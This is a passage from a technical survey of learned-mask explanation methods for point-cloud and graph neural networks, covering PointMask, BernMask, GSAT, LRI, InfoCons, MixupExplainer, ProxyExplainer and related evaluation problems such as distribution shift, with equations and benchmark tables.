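Both methods worked well, and the experiments used the second. Even at a mask value of 0, neither is quite the same as deleting the point. With the first, the network can still compute distances to the dropped point. With the second, the neighbours lose a message and get no replacement. If each point has edges to its five nearest neighbours, deleting one of them brings in the sixth-nearest point, whereas masking its messages leaves messages from only four. The masked point also keeps its representation, so a network that adds up all representations at the end has to apply the mask there too.

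### PointMask

Taghanaki, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *PointMask*, put a masking layer in front of PointNet and trained the two together. A small network computes a mean $\mu_v$ and a standard deviation $s_v$ for each of 2,048 points. The layer then draws a random score $j_v$ and turns it into a mask value:

$$j_v = \mu_v + s_v\,\epsilon_v, \qquad m_v = \max\big(0,\ \sigma(j_v) - t\big), \qquad \epsilon_v \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

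Subtracting the threshold $t$ allows mask values of exactly 0. The layer multiplies each point's coordinates by $m_v$, so all dropped points move to the origin.

The kept points also move, because every mask value is below $1-t$. At $t = 0.5$, a score of 3 gives a mask value of 0.45 and a score of 1 gives 0.23, so two neighbouring points on a table top can end up at 45% and 23% of their original distance from the origin. PointNet can learn to recognise such distorted shapes here because it trains on them.

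The loss combines the usual classification loss for the true label $y$ with a penalty on information:

$$-\log P(y \mid \text{masked cloud}) + \beta \sum_v D_{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu_v, s_v^2)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,1)\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ pulls every score towards pure noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Pure noise sends half of the points to the origin in each pass at $t = 0.5$, and about 92% of them at $t = 0.8$. A point's score stays high only if this helps the classification enough to outweigh the $D_{KL}$ penalty.

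Another weakness of the printed pseudocode is that it pools all points into one vector before computing the 2,048 means and deviations, so each mask value belongs to a position in the list rather than to a particular point. Shuffling the list would leave the pooled vector unchanged, so the same values would go to different points.

Taghanaki and colleagues illustrate the explanations with pictures but measure only the classifier's performance. They added a letter made of points to every training object, using a different letter for each of ten classes, such as an "I" next to every desk. An ordinary PointNet trained on these objects was almost always right when the letters were present, but its accuracy fell to chance without them, even when the added pattern had been a single point. With letters of 256 points, a PointNet trained with PointMask reached 76% on objects without letters, and one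 trained with randomly masked points reached 42%.

This result is useful for robustness, but it also shows that the masking layer changes what the model learns. A correct explanation would highlight the letter for the ordinary PointNet but much more of the desk for the PointMask model.

### BernMask and BernMask-P

Miao and colleagues adapted the two main methods for graphs to produce post-hoc masks for points. BernMask is based on GNNExplainer, and BernMask-P is based on PGExplainer.

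BernMask's penalties are averages over the cloud's $n$ points:

$$\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_v m_v + \frac{\beta}{n}\sum_v \big[-m_v\log m_v - (1-m_v)\log(1-m_v)\big]$$

The balance between the two penalties is therefore the same for clouds of every size, unlike in GNNExplainer. The mask value $m_v = \sigma(M_v)$ of a point without influence rises whenever the adjustable number $M_v$ is greater than $\lambda/\beta$. Miao and colleagues tried 1, 0.1 and 0.01 for both weights. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\beta = 1$, the mask value of such a point rises if it starts above 0.5025, as nearly half of them do if the starting values are spread evenly around 0.5. With equal weights, it rises only if it starts above 0.73.

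They fitted each mask for 500 steps with a learning rate of 0.1 or 0.001. If the optimiser is Adam, the lower rate leaves most masks unfinished, because 500 steps move a value from 0.5 to about 0.62 at most. After the classifier was finished, BernMask-P trained for another 50 or 100 epochs with the same two kinds of penalty. It draws its masks from the binary concrete distribution at a constant temperature of 1.

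Miao and colleagues had to choose all these settings without looking at the correct points, because a user with a real problem doesn't know which points are correct. They chose the settings that gave the best predictions on validation data.

### GSAT's noise in place of a size penalty

Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, had already proposed a different approach for graphs, called GSAT. A GNN encodes the graph, and a small network computes a probability $p_e$ for every edge from its two endpoints. GSAT then keeps or drops each edge at random with that probability, and the same GNN classifies what remains. Everything trains together on the true labels. For a graph with label $y$, the loss is

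$$-\log P(y \mid G_S) + \beta \sum_e \Big[p_e \log\frac{p_e}{\alpha} + (1-p_e)\log\frac{1-p_e}{1-\alpha}\Big]$$

where $G_S$ is the randomly thinned graph and $\alpha$ is 0.7 by default. The sum is the divergence between each edge's coin flip and one that keeps the edge 70% of the time. It is zero at $p_e = 0.7$, 0.36 at $p_e = 1$ and 1.20 at $p_e = 0$. Dropping an edge for certain therefore costs more than keeping it for certain, the opposite of a size penalty.

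As a result, a GNNExplainer value of 0.7 suggests that an edge matters, but in GSAT 0.7 is the default for an edge that makes no difference. The values of edges that matter approach 1, because the classifier makes mistakes when those edges are dropped. The explanation is a ranking of the edges by $p_e$, and the relevant part doesn't have to be small or connected.

The GSAT paper also proves that if a subgraph determines the label, it is an optimal solution of the underlying objective for any $\beta$ between 0 and 1, even if other parts of the graph correlate with the label. However, the proof requires that the label also determine the subgraph, so it doesn't cover molecules that can be toxic for several different reasons.

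### Bernoulli noise tests existence

Learnable randomness injection (LRI) applies this idea to points. Miao and colleagues say a point has existence importance if the label depends on whether the point is there, and location importance if the label depends on where the point is.

LRI-Bernoulli tests existence. An interpreter network computes a probability $p_v$ for every point, and LRI removes the point and its edges with probability $1-p_v$. The classifier receives the remaining cloud $\tilde{C}$ and graph $\tilde{G}$. The two networks minimise

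$$-\log P(y \mid \tilde{C}, \tilde{G}) + \beta \sum_v D_{KL}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(p_v)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\alpha)\big)$$

where $\mathrm{Bern}(p)$ is a coin flip that keeps the point with probability $p$. Miao and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 or 0.7.

We can work out where $p_v$ ends up if it can adjust freely. Suppose losing the point raises the classification loss by $\Delta$. On average, the coin flip then adds $(1-p_v)\Delta$ to the loss, and setting the derivative to zero gives

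$$\log\frac{p_v}{1-p_v} = \log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} + \frac{\Delta}{\beta}$$

The table lists the results for $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\beta = 1$.

| What happens when the point is missing | $p_v$ |
|---|---|
| The loss stays the same | 0.70 |
| The loss rises by 2 | 0.95 |
| The loss rises by 2, but only if an equivalent point is missing too | 0.78 |
| The loss falls by 1 | 0.46 |

A point that misleads the classifier gets a mask value below 0.7, whereas GNNExplainer assigns 0 to both misleading and irrelevant elements. Two equivalent points both get values above the default, but the increase is much smaller than for a point without a substitute. In practice, a shared network computes $p_v$ for all clouds, so it can only approximate these values.

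### Gaussian noise tests location

LRI-Gaussian keeps every point and shifts its position by random noise. For each point, the interpreter computes a covariance matrix $\Sigma_v$, which describes how far the noise reaches in each direction. If $\tilde{C}$ is now the cloud with shifted positions and $\tilde{G}$ the graph built from them, the loss is

$$-\log P(y \mid \tilde{C}, \tilde{G}) + \beta \sum_v D_{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma_v)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, \sigma I)\big)$$

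where $I$ is the identity matrix. The second term pulls the noise towards the same variance $\sigma$ in all directions. Reducing the variance in one direction to a tenth of $\sigma$ adds 0.70 to the divergence, and reducing it to a hundredth adds 1.81. Removing the noise completely would cost an infinite amount, so the interpreter reduces it only where the classifier needs an accurate position. Points with a small determinant $|\Sigma_v|$, and hence little noise, have the highest location importance.

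Miao and colleagues chose $\sigma$ so that the noise is small compared with most coordinates. A high score therefore means the classifier is sensitive to small displacements of a point, not that its prediction requires the point to be present.

The matrix also shows which displacements matter. In a particle detector, each point marks a place where a particle passed through. Moving a point along the particle's track should change the prediction less than moving it sideways, so the noise should be greatest along the track. In a test with a magnetic field of 2 tesla, the direction of greatest noise differed from the particle's true direction by 5.1° on average. An estimate from gradients was off by 22.9° and a random guess by 45°. At 20 tesla, where the tracks curve more, the error was 7.9° for the noise and 36.3° for the gradient estimate.

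Miao and colleagues used a separate training schedule for this test. They first trained the classifier, then trained the interpreter for 500 epochs with the classifier's learning rate at only $10^{-8}$. The classifier hardly changed, so these noise patterns are close to a post-hoc explanation.

### Rebuilding the neighbour graph

Adding noise to a point's position doesn't fully hide where it was if the model also receives a graph built from the original positions. Take three points on a line at 0, 1 and 3, each with an edge to its nearest neighbour. The middle point's nearest neighbour is the one at 0. If noise moves the middle point to 2.5, its nearest neighbour becomes the one at 3. If the model still receives the old edge, that edge can reveal that the point started closer to 0 than to 3, so the noise reduces the classifier's performance less than it should.

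LRI-Gaussian therefore builds a new graph from the shifted positions. A point's nearest neighbours change abruptly, which gives no useful gradient, so LRI also assigns each edge a weight between 0 and 1 that falls smoothly with distance. These weights reduce the influence of all neighbours, so Miao and colleagues compensate by joining each point to about 1.5 times as many neighbours as before.

They tested the effect on detector data from the ActsTrack dataset and evaluated the explanations by AUC, the probability, in percent, that a randomly chosen correct point scores higher than a randomly chosen other point. Chance is 50. With DGCNN, the network of Wang and colleagues, the AUC fell from 94.7 to 67.0 without the rebuilt graph. It fell from 91.9 to 60.6 with Point Transformer, which uses attention, and from 94.4 to 82.5 with EGNN, whose predictions don't change when the cloud rotates. They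 chose settings that encouraged large displacements to make the effect easier to see.

LRI-Bernoulli does not rebuild the graph. It leaves the remaining points where they are and deletes the edges of those it removes.

### A benchmark of four scientific datasets

Miao and colleagues compared these methods on four datasets where the important points are already known from science. Those points may not be a fair reference for what a model used.

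| Dataset | Question for the model | Known points | Points per cloud | Known points per cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActsTrack | Did a Z boson decay into two muons? | Detector hits of those muons | 109 | 23 |
| Tau3Mu | Did a tau particle decay into three muons? | Detector hits of those muons | 17 | 6 |
| SynMol | Does the molecule contain two particular groups of atoms? | Atoms in the two groups | 22 | 7 |
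| PLBind | Does a small molecule bind strongly to the protein? | Amino acids at the binding site | 340 | 132 |

Only clouds labeled "yes" have points known to matter for the label, so the comparison includes only those clouds. The detector data come from simulations, the molecules' labels follow a fixed rule, and the protein data come from measured binding strengths. DGCNN, Point Transformer and EGNN each served as the classifier, with five random seeds per setting. This benchmark's DGCNN uses a graph built from the points' positions, unlike the original DGCNN.

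The next table gives the average AUC against the known points, with standard deviations for the two post-hoc masks. Grad-CAM uses gradients and does not fit a mask.

| Dataset and classifier | BernMask | BernMask-P | PointMask | Grad-CAM | LRI-Bernoulli | LRI-Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActsTrack, DGCNN | 68.9 ± 4.7 | 88.2 ± 3.2 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 90.3 | 95.5 |
| ActsTrack, Point Transformer | 76.9 ± 2.0 | 84.4 ± 2.6 | 50.7 | 83.1 | 87.1 | 93.1 |
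| ActsTrack, EGNN | 50.9 ± 3.9 | 30.8 ± 27.6 | 49.6 | 79.4 | 78.6 | 94.3 |
| Tau3Mu, DGCNN | 54.3 ± 1.2 | 55.0 ± 14.1 | 52.9 | 68.4 | 77.9 | 81.4 |
| Tau3Mu, Point Transformer | 30.0 ± 0.4 | 76.5 ± 4.1 | 57.3 | 80.9 | 77.7 | 79.6 |
| Tau3Mu, EGNN | 72.3 ± 2.7 | 71.0 ± 5.6 | 55.9 | 75.8 | 78.7 | 80.0 |
| SynMol, DGCNN | 49.7 ± 9.2 | 70.5 ± 39.5 | 74.2 | 82.0 | 96.0 | 99.0 |
| SynMol, Point Transformer | 25.3 ± 3.5 | 87.2 ± 6.1 | 72.0 | 85.5 | 91.7 | 95.4 |
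| SynMol, EGNN | 59.8 ± 9.1 | 90.0 ± 7.9 | 65.4 | 57.0 | 90.6 | 97.3 |
| PLBind, DGCNN | 48.2 ± 4.1 | 48.9 ± 5.7 | 51.4 | 53.8 | 55.5 | 51.8 |
| PLBind, Point Transformer | 59.7 ± 2.3 | 56.5 ± 2.8 | 52.9 | 56.5 | 59.5 | 54.1 |
| PLBind, EGNN | 49.8 ± 2.2 | 52.0 ± 6.8 | 50.0 | 49.7 | 57.1 | 50.3 |

The shared generator has a higher average than the per-instance mask in nine of the 12 rows, although some of the differences are well within the deviations. Its runs may also have differed widely. For SynMol with DGCNN, four runs at 88 and one at 0 would give almost exactly the reported 70.5 ± 39.5. For ActsTrack with EGNN, one run at 80 and four at 18.5 would fit. The precision figures support this reading, since an average of 17.4% of the 12 top-ranked points were correct, with a deviation of 32.1, which is consistent with one run at about 75% and four near 3%. A user who trained a single generator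 could get either a good explanation or a badly misleading one.

LRI-Gaussian has the highest AUC in eight of the nine rows outside PLBind. On PLBind, every method's AUC is close to chance, but between 68% and 73% of LRI-Bernoulli's 20 top-ranked amino acids belonged to the binding site, compared with 45% for a random choice. Miao and colleagues suggest that only part of the binding site decides how strongly a molecule binds. They also made LRI treat neighbouring amino acids alike on this dataset, and don't mention doing so for the other methods.

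### What an AUC far below 50 means

A mask with random values has an AUC near 50. BernMask's AUC of 25.3 on SynMol with Point Transformer means that a known atom scored lower than another atom in about three out of four comparisons. The mask therefore contains information about the known atoms, and reversing its ranking would raise the AUC to 74.7. Users with real data would not know to reverse it unless they already knew the correct atoms.

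A follow-up study indicates that the mask also ranked atoms in reverse order of their importance to the model, so it is unlikely that the model relied on other atoms and the mask reported this correctly. In *Towards Understanding Sensitive and Decisive Patterns in Explainable AI*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on the same datasets with ten seeds and more methods. The point version of GNNExplainer again had an AUC of only 26.3 in this setting. They also tested the model with the top-ranked atoms removed and with only those atoms kept, for selections from 20% to 90% of the molecule. The combined score of 27.6 means that accuracy was, on average, about 45 percentage points lower with only the top-ranked atoms than without them.

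The generator was again unstable. PGExplainer's point version had an AUC of 33.5 ± 23.2 on ActsTrack with EGNN but 92.6 ± 1.6 with DGCNN, so the problem depends on the classifier as well as the method.

### Joint training explains a different model

BernMask explains a finished model, while LRI trains a new one that has to work with noisy inputs. The two models may have the same architecture and similar accuracy but rely on different points, so LRI's high scores do not show that it would explain an existing classifier better than BernMask does. Because the models differ, Zhu and colleagues advise against comparing post-hoc and jointly trained methods by how well their explanations reflect the model.

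"Interpretable Geometric Deep Learning via Learnable Randomness Injection" tests whether LRI changes what a model relies on by applying the same post-hoc methods to models trained with and without it. On SynMol, the AUC of integrated gradients rose from 75.7 for ordinary models to 86.1 for models trained with LRI-Gaussian, so the latter seem to rely more on the atoms known to determine the label. But PGExplainer's AUC fell from 71.6 to 42.1 in the same comparison, which doesn't support the paper's statement that every post-hoc method improved.

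The GSAT paper argues that joint training is better because a frozen model was never trained on masked graphs. It also reports that longer training can make post-hoc generators worse. On the molecules of MUTAG, PGExplainer and GraphMask produced good explanations in the first five to ten epochs, but the explanations then deteriorated while the loss kept falling. This is a strong argument for joint training when the goal is to learn which parts of a molecule determine its label. It is much weaker when the goal is to check a model already in use, because joint training would produce a different model and leave the original unchecked.

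GSAT can start from a trained GNN and fine-tune it together with the mask, and LRI can also start from a trained classifier. This may keep the new model closer to the old one, but the weights still change. Prediction quality does not show how much the model has changed. On ActsTrack with EGNN, for example, LRI-Gaussian raised the classification AUC only from 97.5 to 98.9, which could happen with either a small or a large change to the model.

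Joint training also carries the risk that Jethani and colleagues found in L2X, where the selected positions themselves encode the answer. LRI's interpreter could in principle learn such a code because it processes the whole cloud and trains together with the classifier. Random removal makes a code less reliable but does not rule it out. On SynMol and ActsTrack, the close match with the known points is evidence against such a code, but a user without known points would need a separate test.

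### Learned masks for 3D data since 2024

According to *Explainability of Point Cloud Neural Networks Using SMILE* (2024), there are still relatively few explanation methods for point clouds. Several recent ones fit no mask. *LUDO* (2024), a method for reconstructing soft objects, deletes a small patch around each point and measures how much the output changes. This tests the effect of actually removing points, but it requires one run per point. In *Fast and Simple Explainability for Point Cloud Networks*, Levi and Gilboa (2024) score each point by the size of its feature vector just before the network pools all points, and report that this is at least a thousand times faster than existing methods. *XSPLAIN* (2026) works on 3D Gaussian splats, which describe an object as a set of small blurred blobs. It explains a classification by matching parts of the object to parts of known examples.

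InfoCons does train a mask generator, and the classifier stays fixed. The generator reads the point features $z$ from one of the classifier's middle layers and outputs a mask $m$ for them. It then replaces what it suppresses with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$\hat{z} = m \odot z + (1-m) \odot \epsilon$$

The noise has the same mean and variance as the cloud's own features, so a suppressed feature is still a fairly typical input to the later layers. This avoids piling up points at the origin. The loss rewards correct classification and penalises the information that $\hat{z}$ retains about the original features.

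By a middle layer, however, a point's features already contain information from its neighbours, so a low mask value can suppress some of that too, while the point's own information may survive in its neighbours' features. Some networks also keep fewer points in deeper layers, so InfoCons has to spread their mask values over the original points by distance. Li and colleagues recommend a layer that is deep enough to describe the shape but still has more than 256 points.

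The InfoCons mask was tested by deleting the 500 highest-scoring of the 1,024 points in each object from ModelNet40, a dataset of household and other man-made shapes. Lower accuracy afterwards suggests that the deleted points mattered more to the classifier. The DGCNN classifier's accuracy fell to 73.5% with InfoCons, which takes 0.01 seconds per object once trained. Averaging each point's features was just as fast, needed no training and lowered accuracy to 75.1%. Recomputing the InfoCons mask 20 times during the deletion lowered it to 63.7%. LIME3D, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on 1,000 copies of the object with some points removed, lowered it to 45.2% but took 4.5 seconds per object.

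Li and colleagues caution that a larger drop in accuracy doesn't always mean a better explanation. Deleting points in certain places can produce a shape unlike any the classifier has learned, and that alone may lower its accuracy.

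## Does a masked input still show how the model works?

Every learned mask depends on the model's outputs for inputs that the mask has altered. If those inputs differ from everything in the training data, the outputs may reveal little about how the model handles ordinary inputs. In graphs, this problem, called distribution shift, arises from edges at fractional strength and from subgraphs much smaller than any training graph. A mask can also introduce evidence that was not in the original input.

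### Fractional edges

In *From Binary to Continuous*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2025) tested how a GCN trained on unweighted graphs handles fractional edge weights. They used BA-2motifs, a synthetic dataset of 1,000 graphs with 25 nodes each. Each graph has a random base attached to a pattern, either a five-node "house" or a five-node cycle, which determines the label. They gave all pattern edges one weight and all base edges another. Accuracy was high only when both weights were close to 1. In one graph, weights of 0.9 for the pattern and 0.3 for the base reversed a correct prediction. A good explainer should produce weights like these, but a loss that rewards an unchanged prediction would penalize them.

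One cause is that multiplying messages by mask values makes them smaller, which *NICE* (Luo, Yin et al., 2026) calls scale drift. A mask value of 0.5 on every edge halves each message, so in a network that only adds up messages, the signal shrinks to a sixteenth after four layers. Masking reduces the average squared message size in the first layer. *NICE* states that this holds in every layer, but messages in later layers can also grow. For example, if messages of +4 and −4 cancel at a node, masking the negative one raises the sum from 0 to 4. In the paper's measurements on GCN and GIN models, however, messages did shrink, and the gap from unmasked messages usually persisted or widened with depth.

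### Small subgraphs

A hard mask avoids fractional edges but can leave a very small graph. The molecules in MUTAG have about 31 bonds on average, while a nitro group, a known cause of mutations, has only two. *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect using TR3, a dataset of 3,000 tree-shaped graphs, each with a house, cycle or crane attached. The trained model's average score fell from 0.958 on the full graphs to 0.438 on the correct patterns alone. In one case, the model gave the "house" class a probability of 0.21 when shown only the house, but 0.70 when shown a subgraph with less of the relevant structure.

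A simple classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose every training graph has 20 base edges, and graphs in the class "house" have six more that form the pattern. Each base edge adds 0.4 to the logit, each pattern edge adds 1, and the model subtracts 10. The base adds 8 to every training graph, so it cannot separate the classes, but the constant of −10 compensates for it.

| Input | Logit | Probability of "house" |
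|---|---|---|
| Full graph | 4 | 0.982 |
| Base without the pattern | −2 | 0.119 |
| Pattern without the base | −4 | 0.018 |

The pattern accounts for the whole difference between the classes, yet the model gives the pattern alone a lower score for the house class than it gives a graph with no pattern. Whether the base belongs in the explanation depends on the question. The base doesn't explain why the model puts this graph in one class rather than the other, but the model can't classify the graph correctly without it.

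### A soft mask that works and a hard mask that fails

The same classifier can keep its prediction under a soft mask and then change it when the mask is thresholded. With GNNExplainer's loss, a size penalty of $\lambda = 0.05$ and no entropy penalty, the best mask gives all six pattern edges a value of 1. The base edges share the remaining weight, and if they start at equal values, each ends at about 0.74. The probability of "house" under this mask is 0.87.

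The six pattern edges have the six highest mask values, so the ranking is perfect. But if we keep only those six edges, the probability falls to 0.018. A threshold of 0.5 keeps all 26 edges, so it explains nothing. A hard mask preserves the prediction only if it keeps the pattern and at least 11 base edges.

No six-edge subgraph preserves this prediction, so better optimisation would not help. The soft mask hides this problem because it leaves almost three quarters of the base in place. A user who reports the six edges as the explanation should therefore run the model on exactly those edges. *MPGE* (2026), an explainer for molecules, likewise evaluates the final hard subgraph instead of the soft mask that produced it.

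### Evidence that the mask adds

A mask value can make one chemical element resemble another. Suppose a model represents chlorine by the number 2 and fluorine by 1, and atoms pass these numbers to their neighbours. A mask value of 0.5 on the bond to a chlorine atom reduces its message to 1, the same as an unmasked fluorine atom would send, so the masked molecule contains evidence of a fluorine atom that isn't there.

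Yuan and colleagues note that hard masks avoid this problem because they introduce no new numerical values. Hard masks can still introduce new structure, though. The house in BA-2motifs is a square with a triangular roof. If a hard mask drops the edge shared by the square and the roof, the other five edges form a five-node cycle, which is the pattern of the other class. If the prediction then changes, the cause may be the new cycle rather than the model's reliance on the missing edge.

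Dabkowski and Gal produced a mask that changed a picture of a tabby cat almost invisibly, yet stopped the model from classifying it correctly. The mask gave no useful information about where the cat was. Smoothing helps prevent such patterns in images, but it has no direct counterpart in graphs because their edges don't lie on a grid.

### Sampling nearly hard masks

PGExplainer's sampled values mostly stay between 0 and 1, but GraphMask's gates and the straight-through estimator can produce exact zeros and ones.

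Exact sampling removes the fractional weights but not the problem of small subgraphs. In the example with 26 edges, suppose we always keep the pattern and keep each base edge with probability 0.74. The sampled graphs have about 15 base edges on average, and about 98% of them preserve the prediction, but the six top-ranked edges alone still don't. Sampling relies on the graphs drawn during training resembling the subgraph the user will see, and they don't if the user keeps far fewer edges.

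### Replacing messages with noise

Replacing an element can hide its content without leaving a gap. GraphMask uses a learned baseline as the replacement. Dabkowski and Gal blurred the dropped regions of some images, but they noted that blurring leaves much of the evidence intact in pictures with few fine details, such as a seashore.

Luo, Yin and colleagues replace messages with noise of the same length. For a message $m$ and a mask value $\rho$, the model receives

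$$\tilde{m} = \sqrt{\rho}\,m + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ points in a random direction and is as long as $m$. A message of (3, 4) has length 5. At $\rho = 0$, ordinary masking would turn it into (0, 0), while this method replaces it with a random vector of length 5. At intermediate values, the average squared length is still 25.

They compared both operations on two tasks about rings in molecules, keeping either the correct edges or the same number of random ones. The table shows how much the original prediction weakened, on a normalised scale where lower is better.

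| Task and edges kept | Messages set to zero | Messages replaced by noise |
|---|---|---|
| Rings-Count, correct edges | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Rings-Count, random edges | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| Rings-Max, correct edges | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Rings-Max, random edges | 0.48 | 0.13 |

Noise preserved the predictions far better than setting messages to zero, which supports the claim that masking itself causes much of the damage. But it preserved them almost equally well when the kept edges were random. On Rings-Max, setting messages to zero separated the correct edges from the random ones, whereas noise did not. This may be because the noise still carries information through the number and length of the messages. The method assumes that all the evidence lies in a message's direction, and a model that counts neighbours would violate that assumption.

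The full method, NICE, learns a mask under this noise, then scores each edge by how much the prediction recovers as the mask values rise from zero to their learned levels. With a GIN classifier, NICE had the highest AUC against the known patterns on all eight molecular datasets, from 76.5 to 87.1. On the mutagenicity data, its lead over PGExplainer was only 1.5 points.

### Mixing in parts of another graph

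Zhang, Luo and Wei (2023), in *MixupExplainer*, keep the explanation and replace the rest of the graph with material from another graph. They pick a second graph at random, compute masks for both, and combine the first explanation with what the second mask leaves out:

$$M_{\text{mix}} = M_a + (A_b - M_b)$$

Here $M_a$ and $M_b$ are the two edge masks, and $A_b$ contains the edges of the second graph. A few random edges connect the two parts. The loss compares the model's prediction on the mixed graph with the original label. In the 26-edge example, the six pattern edges would have a new base of 20 edges, and the logit would return to 4.

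The method assumes that the rest of a graph doesn't affect the label once we know the explanation, and that any explanation can occur with the rest of any other graph. Suppose a nitro group causes mutations only when it is attached to a certain kind of ring. Mixing could then attach the group to a molecule without such a ring and change the prediction, even though the mask found the right group. The method also needs a good mask for the second graph. Early in training, $M_b$ may miss that graph's own pattern, which then ends up in the mixture.

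Zhang and colleagues prove that the mixed graphs follow the original distribution under the independence assumption. However, the proof doesn't account for the random connecting edges or the change in graph size. A mixed graph keeps the nodes of both originals, so mixing two 25-node BA-2motifs graphs gives a graph with 50 nodes.

The tests used a three-layer GCN and ten random seeds. On BA-2motifs, mixing raised PGExplainer's AUC from 67.9 to 92.0 and GNNExplainer's from 66.0 to 86.9. On MUTAG, PGExplainer gained only 2.8 points, with a standard deviation of about 8. The gains were largest where mixing reduced the shift most. On BA-2motifs, the cosine similarity between the model's representations of the full graph and of the correct pattern alone was 0.58, and mixing raised it to 0.90. On Tree-Cycles, where the similarity was already 0.96, mixing improved the AUC by about one point.

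Another result fits the theory less well. Zhang and colleagues' method can multiply both masks by a factor, and on BA-2motifs a factor of 0.1 gave the best AUC. At that setting, the explanation has at most a tenth of its normal weight, while every edge of the second graph, including those in the pattern the method is supposed to remove, keeps at least 90% of its weight. The mixture may resemble a training graph, but mainly because it is nearly a complete copy of one.

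Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Soft Masks* that a soft mask can't fully remove irrelevant structure, so some of it leaks into the mixture. In the 26-edge example, the optimal soft mask would carry over 74% of the old base, leaving the mixed graph with almost two bases. Their hard-perturbation mixup explainer (HPME) selects a hard subgraph using graph pooling, which condenses a graph into fewer parts. It then swaps whole structures instead of adding weighted edges. They report state-of-the-art results on synthetic and real datasets. Hard selection solves the leakage problem, but the swap still assumes that the explanation and the remainder can be exchanged between graphs. Mistakes also have a larger effect, because a pattern edge that the selection misses disappears completely.

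### Generating proxy graphs

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, object to MixupExplainer's independence assumption. Their method, ProxyExplainer, generates a new surrounding for each explanation. It uses PGExplainer's MLP to select the edges and two autoencoders, networks that compress a graph and rebuild it, to produce the graph that the model receives:

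1. One autoencoder rebuilds the explanation.
2. The other encodes the remaining edges with random noise and rebuilds a variation of them.
3. The method adds the two results to obtain a proxy graph, and the model classifies it.

The autoencoders learn to make the proxy resemble the original graph. They train for several steps, then the explainer trains for one, and the cycle repeats.

To measure the shift, Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared the graphs' node degrees, clustering and spectra. On MUTAG, the proxies were much closer to the original graphs (a total distance of 0.32) than PGExplainer's explanations (0.81) or the correct patterns (1.03).

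Proxy graphs may also restore evidence that the explanation left out. If the mask drops the house, the house is among the remaining edges, which the second autoencoder learns to rebuild. If it succeeds, the proxy contains a house and the model makes the original prediction, so the loss does not penalise the omission. The added noise makes this harder but does not rule it out. ProxyExplainer assumes that the generator preserves the label information in the explanation and destroys any outside it, but the generator's training rewards similarity to the whole graph.

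Published results vary greatly between studies. The table gives the AUC in percent from the ProxyExplainer paper (2024) and the retest by Chen, Ni and colleagues (2025), both of which used three-layer GCNs.

| Dataset | PGExplainer, 2024 | PGExplainer, 2025 | MixupExplainer, 2024 | MixupExplainer, 2025 | ProxyExplainer, 2024 | ProxyExplainer, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2motifs | 73.4 | 67.2 | 90.6 | 84.7 | 93.5 | 72.9 |
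| MUTAG | 83.2 | 53.3 | 86.3 | 79.9 | 97.7 | 61.4 |
| Benzene | 79.3 | 54.1 | 61.1 | 55.5 | 84.5 | 58.4 |
| Alkane-Carbonyl | 66.0 | 77.8 | 81.1 | 44.4 | 93.4 | 67.8 |
| Fluoride-Carbonyl | 70.2 | 78.4 | 70.6 | 66.4 | 75.8 | 71.8 |

The retest trained ten GNNs from different random starts because some gave much less stable explanations than others. The 2024 study also reports ten runs, but its standard deviation for Grad-CAM, which is deterministic, is zero, so those runs probably explained a single trained model. A method that works well on one model may fail on another with the same architecture. In the NICE experiments, which used GIN, ProxyExplainer scored between 60.5 and 66.4 on the four molecular datasets in the table, well below PGExplainer's 76.4 to 85.6. These retests are good evidence that typical-looking proxies do not reliably produce better masks.

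### Correcting the evaluation

Wu and colleagues leave the explainer alone and change the test of its explanations. Their Deconfounded Subgraph Evaluation (DSE) completes a subgraph in many plausible ways, runs the model on each completion, and averages the results. They derive the score from the front-door adjustment, a formula from causal inference:

$$P(Y \mid do(G_s)) = \sum_{G^*} P(G^* \mid G_s) \sum_{G'} P(Y \mid G^*, G')\,P(G')$$

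$do(G_s)$ means that we set the subgraph to $G_s$ ourselves. $G^*$ is a completed graph, and the inner sum averages over the subgraphs $G'$ that could have led to it. The formula is valid if the subgraph affects the prediction only through its completions and if those completions follow the distribution of real graphs.

In one example, a model classified a film review as negative. The explanation was a subgraph containing the word "weak" and the link between "n't" and "funny", but the model's score for it was only 0.385. The average score over 50 completions of the subgraph was 0.913.

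Wu and colleagues then ranked six explainers by each score and compared the rankings with a reference. For TR3 and a dataset of handwritten digits turned into graphs, the reference was the share of selected edges that belonged to the known pattern. For film reviews, the reference came from 70 volunteers.

| Dataset | Rank correlation, subgraph alone | Rank correlation, DSE |
|---|---|---|
| TR3 | 0.011 | 0.943 |
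| Digits | −0.142 | 0.943 |
| Film reviews | 0.657 | 0.714 |

A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, so DSE corrected the order of the explainers almost completely on two datasets. DSE was much less reliable at scoring individual explanations. For GNNExplainer's explanations of digits, the correlation between score and precision rose only from −0.11 to 0.17.

The generator is the method's main weakness. Completing the correct patterns in TR3 raised their average score from 0.438 to 0.603, still far below the 0.958 for full graphs. The generator can add edges but not nodes, so a five-node pattern remains a five-node graph. Some of the sentences it completes are ungrammatical. Its encoder also takes the full graph as input along with the subgraph, so the completion could include evidence that is missing from the explanation, much as in ProxyExplainer.

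### Adapting the model to weighted graphs

Chen, Ni and colleagues instead adapt the model with STORE, the retraining approach mentioned earlier. STORE first trains an explainer on the original GNN and selects a large share of each graph's edges. It gives the selected edges random weights with a high average and the other edges random weights with a low average. It then retrains the GNN on both the original and the weighted graphs, and retrains the explainer on the new GNN. These steps repeat for up to five rounds, as the selection shrinks from 90% of the edges to 10%.

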